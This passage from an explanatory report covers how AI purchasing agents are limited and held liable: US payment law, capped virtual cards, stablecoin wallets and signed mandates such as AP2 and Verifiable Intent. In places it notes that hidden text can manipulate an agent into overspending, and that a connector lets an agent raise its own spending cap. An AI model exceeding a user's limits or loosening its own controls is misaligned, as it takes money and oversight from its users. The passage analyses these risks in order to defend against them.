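Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that purchases by AI could greatly increase what banks owe under Regulation E. Banks have some reason for concern, because they must show that a disputed payment was authorized. Yet a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper allowed, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If a customer denies ever giving an agent access, the bank may struggle to prove otherwise. The Agent Payments Protocol, a payment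 standard led by Google, records what the user allowed in signed mandates, which could help settle such disputes. Klungness and colleagues note that no court has tested this kind of record yet.

The small firm in the running example has less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If its agent pays from a business account by bank transfer, state commercial law generally applies instead. If the firm and its bank have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm usually bears the loss from a payment that nobody authorized.

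### Overspending with a credit card

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. The cardholder owes nothing if a thief orders online with only a stolen card number, according to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. But a cardholder who lends the card to someone who overspends has to pay for any charges made before the cardholder notifies the issuer. The same is true of debit cards.

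If these rules treat an agent like a person who has borrowed the card, the user's position is as follows:

| What happened | Does a consumer pay with a debit card? | Does the user pay with a credit card? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card | Up to $50 after a prompt report, more after a delay | Up to $50, or nothing if the thief only used the number online |
| The agent exceeds its user's limit | Yes, in full | Yes, in full |
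| The agent keeps buying after the user has told the bank or issuer that it is no longer authorized | No | No |

Regulation Z has a broader test of authority than Regulation E. The person using the card may have actual, implied or apparent authority, and state law decides whether any of these exists. Apparent authority means, roughly, that the cardholder's conduct gave others good reason to believe the person had permission. An agent that exceeds its private instructions could still have apparent authority, because the shop sees a valid card and doesn't know about the $200 limit.

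Unlike Regulation E, these limits on liability also protect businesses, as the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* explains. An issuer that provides ten or more cards for a company's employees can agree on different terms with the company, but not with a business clearly too small to need ten cards. The small office therefore has better protection against theft with a credit card than with a debit card, but this protection doesn't help if its own agent overspends.

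If a merchant fails to resolve a dispute about a credit card purchase, the consumer can also raise the same claim against the card issuer and withhold the unpaid amount. The purchase must normally exceed $50 and have taken place in the consumer's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law determines where an online purchase took place. This right does not cover the firm's business purchases.

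The consumer also needs a valid claim against the merchant. If the agent orders a $600 chair and the shop delivers that chair in good condition, the shop has done what it promised. The consumer would have a stronger case if the wrong chair arrived.

Some consumers may dispute such purchases anyway. Regulation Z lets them contest goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and Goodwin expects some people to describe purchases they merely dislike in those terms. If the issuer accepts the claim, the merchant usually bears the loss. A merchant with too many disputes may also face penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

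The major card networks go further than the law and promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorized transactions. This helps after a theft, but probably not when the user gave the agent permission to pay.

### Claims against the agent's provider

A user who cannot recover the money from the bank or the shop may seek it from the company that supplied the agent. US payment law has no rule for deciding that dispute. Goodwin expects courts to apply general legal principles case by case and to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

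Disputes are easier to resolve when the agent broke a clear limit than when the condition was unstated. If the user set a $200 maximum in the provider's settings and the agent spent $600, the record shows what the user allowed. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the user's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious requirement.

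Even a strong claim may not be worth pursuing, and most users would probably accept a $600 loss. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would bring small claims, because legal costs are high and online services often use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. It is also unclear whether an AI tool is legally an agent with a duty to put the user's interests first.

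### Who has reason to set a tight limit

Users have the most to gain from tight limits, because they usually pay when their agents overspend. But they cannot build hard limits into the systems of banks or providers, so they have to choose from the controls those companies offer.

An issuer has much less at stake in each purchase than a broker has in a large order. If a broker's customer cannot pay for its trades, the broker may have to. A card issuer also loses money if a cardholder fails to repay, but its credit limit already addresses that risk. As long as the firm can pay its bill, the issuer earns its fee on the $600 chair whether the firm wanted the chair or not. But the issuer has to handle complaints and disputes, which gives it some reason to offer caps.

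Banks can also avoid the problem by refusing to deal with agents. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that large banks were moving to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts by November 2026, and that lawyers expected the growing use of agents to lead to litigation. Shutting agents out protects the bank but may push users toward payment services with weaker protections.

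Agent providers have mixed incentives. Visa's rules and the risk of lawsuits give them a reason to enforce limits, and Goodwin advises them to ask for confirmation when a merchant or an amount is unusual. But Goodwin notes that asking users to review the terms before every purchase would make the product less attractive. A provider that bears little of the loss from a bad purchase is likely to interrupt users less often.

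Merchants may lose money in disputes, but they do not set the user's limits and usually cannot see them. Large merchants can use contracts to require the agent's provider to cover these losses, but small merchants rarely have the bargaining power to do so.

Shifting liability would change these incentives. The Center for Data Innovation wants the CFPB to update Regulation E, which it says leaves consumers without their usual right to dispute a payment when an agent makes a mistake. In December 2026, California was examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). If banks had to cover more of the overspending, they would have a stronger reason to enforce tight caps, but also to block agents entirely. Some participants at the bankers' symposium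 doubted that shifting liability would produce the best behavior. A narrower rule could make issuers pay only when they approve a charge above a cap they had agreed to enforce, which would encourage them to enforce caps reliably without making them responsible for every poor purchase.

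## Virtual cards and wallets with a cap on each purchase

Some companies sell virtual cards made for agents. The firm using the agent sets the limits before it hands over the card, and the issuer declines any charge above them. Wallets that hold digital dollars offer similar caps. These are hard limits as long as the agent cannot change the settings, but a merchant can sometimes collect more than a card's cap allows.

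### The office agent's limits as card settings

Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses create their own cards. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes how a firm can give each agent a separate virtual card. The firm creates the card, sets its limits and can label it with details such as the agent's name and the order it is meant to pay for. Stripe's settings give amounts in cents, so the office agent's limits would look like this:

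| Rule | Stripe setting |
|---|---|
| At most $200 per purchase | Amount 20000, interval "per_authorization" |
| At most $1,000 per calendar month | Amount 100000, interval "monthly" |
| Only certain types of shop (optional) | A list of allowed merchant categories |
| Ask a human above $100 | None; the firm has to add its own check |

Each month starts at midnight UTC, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, so an office in New York can start spending the next month's $1,000 on the last evening of the current month.

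If the firm sets no spending limits, Stripe applies a default of $500 per day, which would allow up to $15,500 in a 31-day month. Stripe also blocks any single charge above $10,000 unless the firm asks it to remove that limit.

### From the shop's request to the issuer's answer

When the agent enters the card number to buy the $84 cartridge, the request goes through the steps in Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*:

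1. The card network sends Stripe the request. It contains the amount and the shop's name, location and category.
2. Stripe checks that the card is active, that there is enough money and that the limits allow the charge. The cartridge passes. A $240 chair would fail here, and Stripe would decline it without asking the firm.
3. If the firm has set up a server to make its own decisions, Stripe asks it to approve or decline the charge. The server might decline because the shop's name doesn't match the order. If the firm has no such server, Stripe approves the charge.
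4. Stripe sends the answer back through the network. If the answer is yes, it also sets aside $84 of the firm's money for the shop to collect.

According to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*, the firm's server has two seconds to answer, which is too short for a person to review a purchase. To enforce the $100 threshold, the firm would have to record a person's approval before the agent pays and have its server decline any charge over $100 that has no recorded approval.

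If the server doesn't answer in time, Stripe follows the default the firm has chosen. The office should set that default to decline, because otherwise a server failure would let through unapproved purchases of up to $200.

### A card for one purchase, one shop or any shop

The firm can limit where a card works, how often it can be used and how much can be charged to it. The table below compares three cards that are unused at the start of the month. The single-purchase card has a $100 cap, which leaves some room above the cartridge's expected price of $84. The other two have the office agent's usual caps.

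| Card | Most a thief with the card number could spend | Most an agent that keeps reordering an $84 cartridge could spend |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase | $100, or nothing once the agent has used the card | $84 |
| One shop | $1,000 a month, all at that shop | $924 a month |
| Any shop | $1,000 a month | $924 a month |

These figures assume that shops collect only the amounts the issuer approved.

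A single-use card gives the best protection against a stolen card number, because the number is nearly useless after the agent has paid. Stripe can cancel such a card automatically after one payment, according to its *Issuing lifecycle controls*. But single-use cards don't limit total spending if the firm's software creates a new one whenever the agent asks. An agent stuck in a loop would get a new card for each purchase, and only a limit across all its cards would stop it.

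Tying a card to one shop helps mainly against theft, because a thief can buy only what that shop sells. It helps less if the shop is a large online marketplace, and it doesn't stop an agent from repeatedly reordering from that shop. Stripe offers this kind of lock only in a private preview. Firms outside the preview can have their own server check the shop's name.

Single-use cards don't work well at some shops. A shop may test a card with a small charge that it never collects, and Fluz's *Create Single Use Virtual Cards* warns that such a test may lock the card. Stripe ignores uncollected tests of $1 or less when it counts payments, but allows only one such test on a single-use card. A shop that requests a separate authorization for each parcel would also have problems with every request after the first.

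A subscription needs a reusable card. Stripe allows recurring charges on expired cards, so the firm has to cancel the card to stop them.

### Company cards for agents

In August 2026, Mercury (2026), a financial technology company that offers business banking services, announced dedicated cards for agents. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, Mercury's chief executive said customers had already been giving their agents ordinary virtual cards.

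According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, a firm's agent can look up its card's number, expiry date and security code and enter them at a checkout. It can't unfreeze the card or read the numbers of the firm's other cards. Only a person can create an agent card or change its limit, and the firm can't turn these protections off.

The office agent's rules don't quite fit Mercury's settings. The person who creates the card chooses a daily, weekly or monthly limit, and Mercury does not list a per-purchase cap as an option. Under a $1,000 monthly limit, the agent could spend the full amount on one chair. A $200 daily limit would block that chair but allow up to $6,200 in a 31-day month. It would also stop the agent from buying two $140 lamps on the same day, even if a person had approved both.

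Mercury also acknowledges that once the agent retrieves the card details, they move to wherever the agent runs, including the AI provider's systems, and Mercury no longer controls how they are stored. A firm is responsible for its agent's purchases as it would be for an employee's, though it can still dispute charges.

Ramp, which sells expense management software, offers a narrower card in early access. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* describes a card for one agent and one transaction, with a spending cap and locked to a chosen seller. The card uses a payment token from Visa, and Ramp claims in its marketing that an intercepted token is useless. A thief who got the token before the agent used it might still be able to buy something from the same seller, but the possible loss is much smaller than with a reusable card number.

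Other tools give the AI more control over the card. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* lists a connector that lets the AI model Claude manage virtual cards from the company Privacy.com. The connector's commands include creating a card, reading its number and updating its spending limit. A purchasing agent that can use all three without a person's approval can raise its own cap, so the cap is only advisory.

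### When the final charge is higher than the approved one

After the issuer authorizes a charge, the shop collects the money in a step called capture. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, spending limits do not apply to captures, and a capture of an approved charge always succeeds, even if the firm has since deactivated the card.

Suppose the office agent has spent $800 this month and orders a catered lunch for $190. Stripe approves the charge, because it is below the $200 cap and brings the month's total to $990. The caterer then adds an 18% tip of $34.20 and collects $224.20. The purchase is now over its cap and the month's total is $1,024.20, but Stripe still pays the full amount.

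Shops normally collect payment within a day, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days. A hotel may also request more money during a stay, for example $20 for room service on top of $100 for the room. The firm can decline the increase because the hotel asks for a new authorization, but a restaurant can add a tip without one.

A US fuel pump requests $1 before the final price is known, and Stripe sets aside $100 by default until it learns the actual amount. Purchases in a foreign currency also start with an estimate. Stripe converts the price at the card network's daily rate, and the dollar amount can change until the shop collects payment.

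A merchant can even collect money without an authorization, or after the issuer has declined one. Sometimes there is a good reason. Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)* gives the example of card terminals on planes, which usually have no internet connection and send their charges after landing. Stripe says network rules require it to process these forced charges. In one of its examples, Stripe cancels a single-use card after a $15 payment, but the merchant then forces through another $5.

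The firm can dispute such charges only after the money has left its account. Stripe suggests using software to compare each final amount with the approved one and flag large differences. A dispute expires if the firm does not submit it within 110 days of the charge clearing.

The firm can set a lower cap to leave room for tips. A cap of about $166 would keep the total within $200 after a 20% tip. No cap stops a forced charge, but such a charge has to come from the merchant's side of the payment. An agent or a thief with only the card number therefore cannot make one, and the firm knows which merchant to dispute it with.

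### What a merchant category leaves open

A merchant category describes the type of business, so it is a rough way to control what an agent buys. Stripe gives the example of a travel agent's card that works at airlines and hotels but not at restaurants. The same card could still pay for dinner if the hotel added it to the room bill.

The firm might let the office agent buy only from office supply stores. A thief who stole the card number then couldn't use it for flights or jewelry. Ramp also recommends category limits to prevent gift card purchases, but they would not stop the agent from buying a $180 gift card at an office supply store. A general marketplace is a bigger problem, because allowing it lets the agent buy almost anything, while blocking it may remove the cheapest source of toner.

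A spending limit for one category does not cover purchases in others. If the firm sets only a $1,000 monthly limit for office supply stores and forgets to block other categories, Stripe's default limit of $500 a day may not cover those other purchases either, because Stripe adds it only when a firm sets no spending limits. The agent might then be able to charge up to $10,000 at a time at other shops, if the firm has enough money available.

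### Prefunded balances and credit lines

With a prefunded card, the firm moves money into a separate balance, and the issuer declines any charge larger than what is left. If the firm puts in $1,000 on the first of each month and nothing remains from the month before, the balance works as a monthly cap.

A balance can also cap spending more reliably than a spending limit when an agent buys very quickly. Stripe deducts each charge from the balance when it approves the charge, but its running total for a monthly limit can lag by up to 30 seconds, so an agent that placed several orders in that time might exceed the limit.

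The disadvantage is that useful purchases fail when the money runs out. Moving money from a US bank account can take up to five business days, according to Stripe's *Issuing balance*, although Stripe can send a warning when the balance is low. A firm might automate the transfers to avoid this, but then the balance would no longer limit what the agent can spend. The firm's Stripe cards also share the balance, so one agent could use up money meant for another.

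HCB, a platform that provides Stripe cards to organizations, notes that it can't reject a final charge above the approved amount, so an organization's prefunded balance may fall below zero.

With a card on a credit line, the issuer pays the shop and the firm repays the issuer later. Stripe also offers eligible businesses a version in which they typically repay it the day after a purchase. The firm doesn't have to tie up money in advance, but someone has to remember to set the $1,000 monthly cap, because the credit limit may be much higher.

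A prefunded card may lack a credit card's legal protection against theft. A prefunded balance is probably still safer for a small firm that worries mainly about its own agent, but a firm more worried about theft might prefer a credit card with a tight cap.

### Stablecoin wallets

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. An agent can send stablecoins such as USDC straight from a wallet to a seller. The seller receives the exact amount sent and can't add a tip later. But a mistaken payment is harder to recover, because there is no card issuer to handle a dispute.

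Sending stablecoins requires a secret key, so a wallet provider that holds the key can refuse to sign a payment above the cap. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes such a wallet, with caps per transaction and per session. Coinbase keeps the key on its own systems, where the agent cannot read it, and checks the limits before it sends a payment. A session cap may not limit the monthly total. If every session starts with a new $300 allowance, five sessions would allow $1,500.

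Circle, which issues USDC, requires users who set their own limits to choose caps per transaction, day, week and month. The office could set the transaction cap at 200 USDC and each of the other three at 1,000. Without custom limits, the wallet can move only 100 USDC a month, much less than Stripe's default of $500 a day. Circle emails a code to confirm each new limit, so the office also has to keep the agent out of that inbox.

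Circle runs these checks on its own servers, so they cover only payments that go through Circle. A wallet's owner can give another party an allowance, which is permission to withdraw tokens up to a certain amount. Circle counts the full allowance against the caps when the owner grants it. But if the owner granted the allowance before setting the caps, the other party can still use it without passing Circle's checks.

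MetaMask, another wallet provider, also checks payments on its server. Its policies include a limit on how much can leave the wallet in any 24 hours, according to MetaMask's *Architecture*. Users who choose to hold the key themselves can't use the modes that enforce these policies.

A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, can enforce a limit without the provider's server. With Coinbase's *Spend Permissions*, the user signs a permission that specifies who may spend, which token, how much and over what period. The contract tracks the amount spent and blocks anything over the limit. The agent must use its own key, because with the key to the user's account it could spend without the permission.

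The contract could enforce something close to the office agent's monthly cap, such as 1,000 USDC every 30 days. But the permission has no field for a cap on each purchase or the type of seller. Coinbase offers separate policies, which it checks on its own servers, that can limit the value of each transaction. The firm could use the contract for the total and a server policy for the $200 cap.

Few office suppliers accept stablecoins directly. Oobit sells agent cards that draw on a firm's stablecoin holdings, according to The Paypers' *Oobit launches programmable cards for AI agents*. The cards let the agent buy from ordinary shops, but the final charge can again exceed the approved amount.

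## Signed mandates in the card networks' agent programs

A virtual card limits how much an agent can spend, but the shop can't see that limit and the issuer rarely knows what the money is for. A mandate, the signed record of what the user allows, provides some of this missing information. Before accepting a purchase, shops and payment companies can compare it with the mandate. Google and Mastercard have published designs for such records, and Visa asks agents to register a similar instruction before they pay.

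### What a signature adds to a capped card

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the text. If someone changes "$100" to "$1,000" after the user has signed, the check fails.

Suppose the office manager wants the agent to buy toner overnight. A mandate could allow it to buy one cartridge with a stated product number, from either of two shops, for at most $100, before Friday. The shop can check the product, and the company that releases the card details can check the price.

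A mandate protects the firm only where someone checks it. If the agent also has an ordinary card number, the agent or a thief who copies the number can spend money at any shop that doesn't check mandates. The firm still needs the issuer's cap for those purchases.

### How AP2 handles a purchase in the user's absence

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. A new version in April 2026 added support for purchases made while the user is absent, as Nawrocki reported in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (2026).

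AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles, and one company may fill several of them:

- The shopping agent finds the goods and puts the order together.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what the agent wants permission to do and asks for consent. It must run on ordinary code, without a language model.
- The merchant supplies the goods and sets the price.
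- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a payment token.
- The merchant's payment processor handles the payment.

AP2 has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. Either type can be open, stating conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorizing a specific purchase.

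AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the steps. For the office's toner, they would be:

1. The agent turns the manager's request into two open mandates. One lists acceptable cartridges and shops, and the other sets the maximum price.
2. The trusted screen shows both mandates to the manager, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. The screen's software gets them signed and adds the agent's public key to each. The manager can now leave.
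3. The agent finds a cartridge for $84 and goes to the checkout. The shop signs a record of the basket and the price.
4. The agent's software creates a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and signs them with the agent's private key.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, compares the payment with the manager's limits and releases a payment token if everything matches. The card network may run the same checks.
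6. The shop receives the token and the open and closed checkout mandates. It checks that the basket is the one it signed and that the manager allowed those goods.
7. The shop's processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and handles the payment.
8. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

Both closed mandates contain the hash of the shop's signed checkout. A hash is a short code that software computes from a document, and changing a single character of the document changes the code. A payment mandate for an $84 cartridge therefore can't be used to buy an $84 gift card.

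| Document | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The user, or the agent's provider after the user consents | Merchant |
| Open payment mandate | The user, or the agent's provider after the user consents | Credential provider, processor and, where relevant, card network |
| Checkout | Merchant | Merchant, against the closed checkout mandate |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | Merchant |
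| Closed payment mandate | Agent | Credential provider, processor and, where relevant, card network |

A merchant or payment company may use a language model to communicate with the agent, but it must run these checks in ordinary code.

### The agent's key and the user's signature

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hidden text from manipulating a language model, so they treat every model as a possible attacker, including the one in the user's own shopping agent.

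The model must not have access to the agent's private key. A thief who copies an open mandate can't use it without that key, but a manipulated model that could sign anything would be as dangerous as a thief who had the key. AP2 suggests that ordinary code hold the key and check each closed mandate before signing it.

That code must also refuse to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until a receipt shows that the first one failed. Credential providers and card networks may also reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. If the agent's software fails and no one else checks for duplicates, the agent could buy several cartridges on an approval for one $84 cartridge.

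There are also two ways to produce the user's signature. In one, a bank or another trusted issuer has already given the user a digital credential, and the trusted screen signs with it. In the other, the agent provider runs the screen and signs with its own key. The second way is simpler for the user, who needs no credential, but every shop and payment company has to decide which agent providers to trust. It also produces weaker evidence in a dispute between the firm and the provider, because the provider would rely on its own signature to show that the firm agreed.

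Each company sees only part of the record. If the manager approved three shops, the agent reveals only the one it is buying from. The shop doesn't need the maximum price for its checks either, and the firm has good reason to keep it private, because a seller that knew the agent could pay $100 might charge $99 for an $84 cartridge. But AP2 allows a shop to act as its own payment processor, in which case it may see the maximum.

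### AP2's payment limits and a $199 purchase

An open payment mandate can contain eight kinds of limit, which AP2's *Payment Mandate* calls constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The payment is no higher than a maximum and, if the user sets one, no lower than a minimum |
| Allowed payees | The money goes to a merchant on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | The agent pays with a card or account on the list |
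| Allowed payment initiation service providers | Any company that starts the payment for the user is on the list |
| Execution date | The payment takes place within a set period |
| Reference | The payment belongs to a purchase under the matching open checkout mandate |
| Agent recurrence | The agent reuses the mandate no more often than the user allows |
| Budget | Repeated payments stay within a total |

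Only the reference is compulsory, so a user could sign an open payment mandate with no maximum price. The trusted screen should make such an omission obvious. If a company checking the mandate doesn't recognize a constraint, it must treat the check as failed. This prevents an agent from getting around a new type of limit by taking the mandate to a company with old software.

AP2's documentation includes a complete example in which an agent buys a pair of sneakers for $199 under a mandate with a $200 maximum. The amounts are in cents, so the credential provider checks that:

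0 ≤ 19,900 ≤ 20,000

The purchase passes. Both amounts are in US dollars, the shop is on the list of allowed payees, and the payment refers to the right checkout mandate. The open mandate is valid for one hour, and the agent closes it 13 seconds after it is created. A $201 pair would fail because it exceeds the $200 limit. A $195 pair with $9 of sales tax would also fail, because the check uses the full payment of $204.

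The office agent could not make the $199 purchase alone, because it must ask a human to approve anything above $100. The firm would set the maximum in its open mandates to 10,000 cents ($100). For anything more expensive, the manager would see the finished basket and approve the closed mandates directly. That approval covers whatever amount is on the screen, so the firm would still need its card to enforce the $200 cap.

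The checkout mandate has its own constraints, one on the shops and one on the goods. The constraint on goods lists product numbers and quantities, and the basket must match it exactly. If the manager allowed one cartridge, the shop must reject a basket with two cartridges or a cartridge and a cable.

This is a much tighter control than a merchant category, but someone has to choose the product numbers. The manager asked for toner "at a decent price", and the agent turned that into a list of cartridges and a maximum. If it listed a cartridge for the wrong printer, the manager can catch the mistake only on the trusted screen, because every later check will pass.

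### A possible hundredfold error

AP2's documentation is inconsistent about the unit of the maximum price. It defines the amount range in whole cents, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which look like dollars. The documentation states no unit for the budget constraint, which has an example of 1000.00.

If the program that writes a mandate and the program that checks it use different units, a $200 maximum could become 100 times too high or too low:

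| Number in the mandate | Unit the writer meant | Unit the checker assumes | Effective maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20000 | Cents | Cents | $200 |
| 20000 | Cents | Dollars | $20,000 |
| 200.00 | Dollars | Cents | $2 |
| 200.00 | Dollars | Dollars | $200 |

The firm would soon notice a $2 maximum, because the agent couldn't buy even the $84 cartridge. A $20,000 maximum is more dangerous, because every routine order would still go through and the firm would discover the mistake only after the agent overspent.

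A program that compares the raw numbers 19900 and 20000 avoids this mistake. The dangerous case arises only when a program converts the payment to $199 but reads the maximum as $20,000. A strict program would also refuse 100.50, because it isn't a whole number, but it might accept 200.00.

The example was still uncorrected on August 25, 2026, about four months after AP2 version 0.2 came out. The sneaker example follows the definition and uses 20000 for $200, so the designers almost certainly intended amounts to be in cents. But its readable copy of the shop's checkout lists the price in dollars, as 199.0. A developer can catch the problem by testing a $200 mandate with an $84 order, which should pass, and a $201 order, which should fail.

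### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and released it in March 2026. It is compatible with AP2, but other payment protocols can use it too. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes it as a draft, version 0.1. The record has up to three layers:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
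| 2, with the user present | User's device | The final basket and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, in the user's absence | User's device | The user's limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, only in the user's absence | Agent | The final payment for the card network and the final basket for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Each layer contains the key needed to check the next one. To check an unattended purchase, the card network confirms that the agent's signature matches the key in the second layer. It then confirms that the second layer's signature matches the key in the first, which the credential provider has signed. An agent can't create its own permission because it doesn't have the user's device key.

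The third layer lasts only a few minutes, so a thief who copies it has little time to use it. The second layer is a bigger risk. If the manager signs a 30-day permission, someone who manipulates the agent has up to 30 days to exploit it. AP2 recommends making an open mandate last only as long as the task requires, and its sneaker example allows an hour.

A 30-day limit also doesn't quite match the office's calendar month. A permission that the manager signs at 9 a.m. on January 1 expires at 9 a.m. on January 31, so the agent would need a new one for the rest of that day.

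Software can enforce only some of what the user signs. It can check the amount, the payee and the merchant against the user's limits. A product's name, brand, color and size are included as context. They are part of the signed record, so nobody can change them unnoticed, but a purchase that contradicts them may still go through.

Mastercard gives the example of a user who asks for a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. Software can check the price and the shop, but it can't decide how many balls "some" means or whether the racket suits the player. Similarly, if the manager's mandate describes black toner and the agent buys magenta for $84, all the signatures could still be valid. The description would help anyone who reviews the purchase later, because it shows what the manager wanted.

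Mastercard's Agent Pay program lets AI agents pay with its cards. In March, Mastercard planned to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay within months, according to its chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. Agent Pay would make the payment, and Verifiable Intent would prove that the user had allowed it. A merchant could also use that proof to decide whether an unattended purchase needs further confirmation.

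Several payment companies, including Adyen, Fiserv and Checkout.com, praised the plan in Mastercard's announcement. Their support makes adoption more likely, but it doesn't show that merchants are checking these records.

### Visa's purchase instructions

Visa Intelligent Commerce requires a spending limit before the agent can get the card details. According to Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), the agent must send Visa a purchase instruction that describes the purchase and gives a currency, an expiry time and a decline threshold, which is the price above which the payment should fail. The instruction can also include a preferred merchant and a quantity.

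The customer first enrolls a card, which Visa replaces with a token. When the customer asks for something and verifies their identity, the agent sends the purchase instruction and receives an ID for it. The agent then shows the customer a list of suitable products. Once the customer has chosen a product and a card, the agent requests the payment credentials. This request must contain the instruction's ID, the merchant's name and web address, and the total price. After paying, the agent reports the purchase to Visa.

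The instruction for the toner might have a $100 threshold and expire on Friday evening. If the agent requested credentials for a $240 purchase, Visa could refuse.

But the total in that request comes from the agent's side. A faulty agent might report $84 and then submit a $240 order. To catch this, Visa or the issuer has to compare the threshold with the amount the shop charges.

A required field doesn't guarantee a sensible limit either. One sample instruction in Visa's guide has a threshold of $10,000 and no preferred merchant. In another sample, the agent updates the instruction and changes the threshold to $100. If an agent could raise its own threshold this way, the limit would be only advisory. Visa requires each update to include details of how the customer or device was verified, which should prevent this if the agent can't supply those details itself.

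In this guide, the customer is present to choose the product and the card, so the threshold is a second check against a wrong price. In a fully unattended purchase, the threshold would have to provide much more of the protection. The guide dates from late 2025, when the passkey service that verifies customers was still a pilot, according to Visa.

### Limits inside a payment token

OpenAI and Stripe took a simpler approach in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, which they published in September 2025 together with Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. The protocol puts the limits in the payment token. To request a token, the agent's platform must state a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. The merchant can charge the token only within those limits.

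The three systems differ in which limits they require:

| | Maximum amount | Merchant | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 open payment mandate | Optional, in cents | Optional list | Optional, but AP2 recommends a short one |
| Visa purchase instruction | Required, in dollars | Optional | Required |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | Required, in cents | Required | Required |

The token works much like a single-purchase card locked to one shop. If the manager approves an $84 cartridge, the token's limit can be exactly $84. A thief who copied it couldn't use it at another shop, and it would soon expire.

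But the agent has to know the shop and the basket before the platform can request the token. This works for a purchase the user has just approved, but it doesn't let the manager approve "toner from any of these three shops for up to $100" in advance and leave the agent to buy it later, as AP2's open mandates do.

The token also lacks the user's signature. It shows what the payment company will allow, but another company can't tell from the token alone that the user agreed to it, so the platform has to keep its own record of the user's approval. That record is probably enough for an $84 purchase the user approved a minute earlier. Signed limits are more valuable when hours or days pass between approval and purchase.

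A firm that uses Visa's instructions alongside AP2 or Stripe's cards would write the same $200 limit as 200.00 for Visa and 20000 for the others. Mixing dollars and cents this way makes a hundredfold error more likely.

### What a valid mandate proves

A valid mandate for an unattended purchase is good evidence that someone with access to the signing key approved a set of limits, that nobody has changed those limits since, that the agent named in the mandate made the purchase, and that the purchase met every limit that software could check. In AP2, the shop's signature also shows which basket and price the shop offered.

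A signed mandate doesn't prove that the right person approved the purchase. Someone who has stolen an unlocked phone may be able to approve a mandate, and where the agent's provider signs, everyone else has to trust that the provider asked the user. The signature also doesn't prove that the person understood what was on the screen, since a manager who approves a long list of product numbers without reading it produces the same signature as one who checks every line.

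A valid mandate doesn't prove that the purchase was a good one. AP2's documentation acknowledges that manipulated agents may choose bad products, and the protocol relies on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. A mandate with a $100 maximum is still valid if the agent pays $99 for an $84 cartridge or buys a cartridge the office doesn't need.

Mandates may be more useful after a purchase has gone wrong. AP2 lets the parties to a dispute bring together the checkout mandate, the payment mandate and their receipts. Whoever examines them recomputes the hash of the shop's checkout and confirms that both mandates match it and that each receipt belongs to the right mandate. If everything matches, the records show what the user approved, what the shop offered and what the payment companies accepted.

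This evidence can help either side in a dispute. If the manager signed an open mandate for a particular $90 lamp and later denies authorizing it, the mandate would support the shop and the issuer. If the agent paid $600 for a chair when the mandate set a $200 maximum, the mandate would show that a company failed to check the limit. The manager's firm would then have a stronger claim against that company, although US payment law might still treat the payment as authorized.

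The agent and the merchant hold the checkout mandate, while the card network and the processor hold the payment mandate, so an issuer that wants to know what the agent bought may have to ask the merchant. AP2's designers say an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be valuable, but version 0.2 doesn't include one or specify how long companies must keep the mandates. Stripe gives its card customers 110 days to submit a dispute, so mandates deleted after three months would be gone before some disputes began.

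AP2 and Verifiable Intent leave it to others, mainly the card networks, to resolve disputes and decide who pays. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* said when AP2 came out that each platform may need its own agreements if networks and regulators don't accept mandates as sufficient proof of authority. A mandate would then be one piece of evidence among others, and its weight would depend on those agreements.

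A mandate also doesn't replace the card network's rules on the final charge. If a caterer adds a tip to an approved charge of $190, the closed payment mandate can only help the firm contest the difference afterwards.

### The move to FIDO and what is in use

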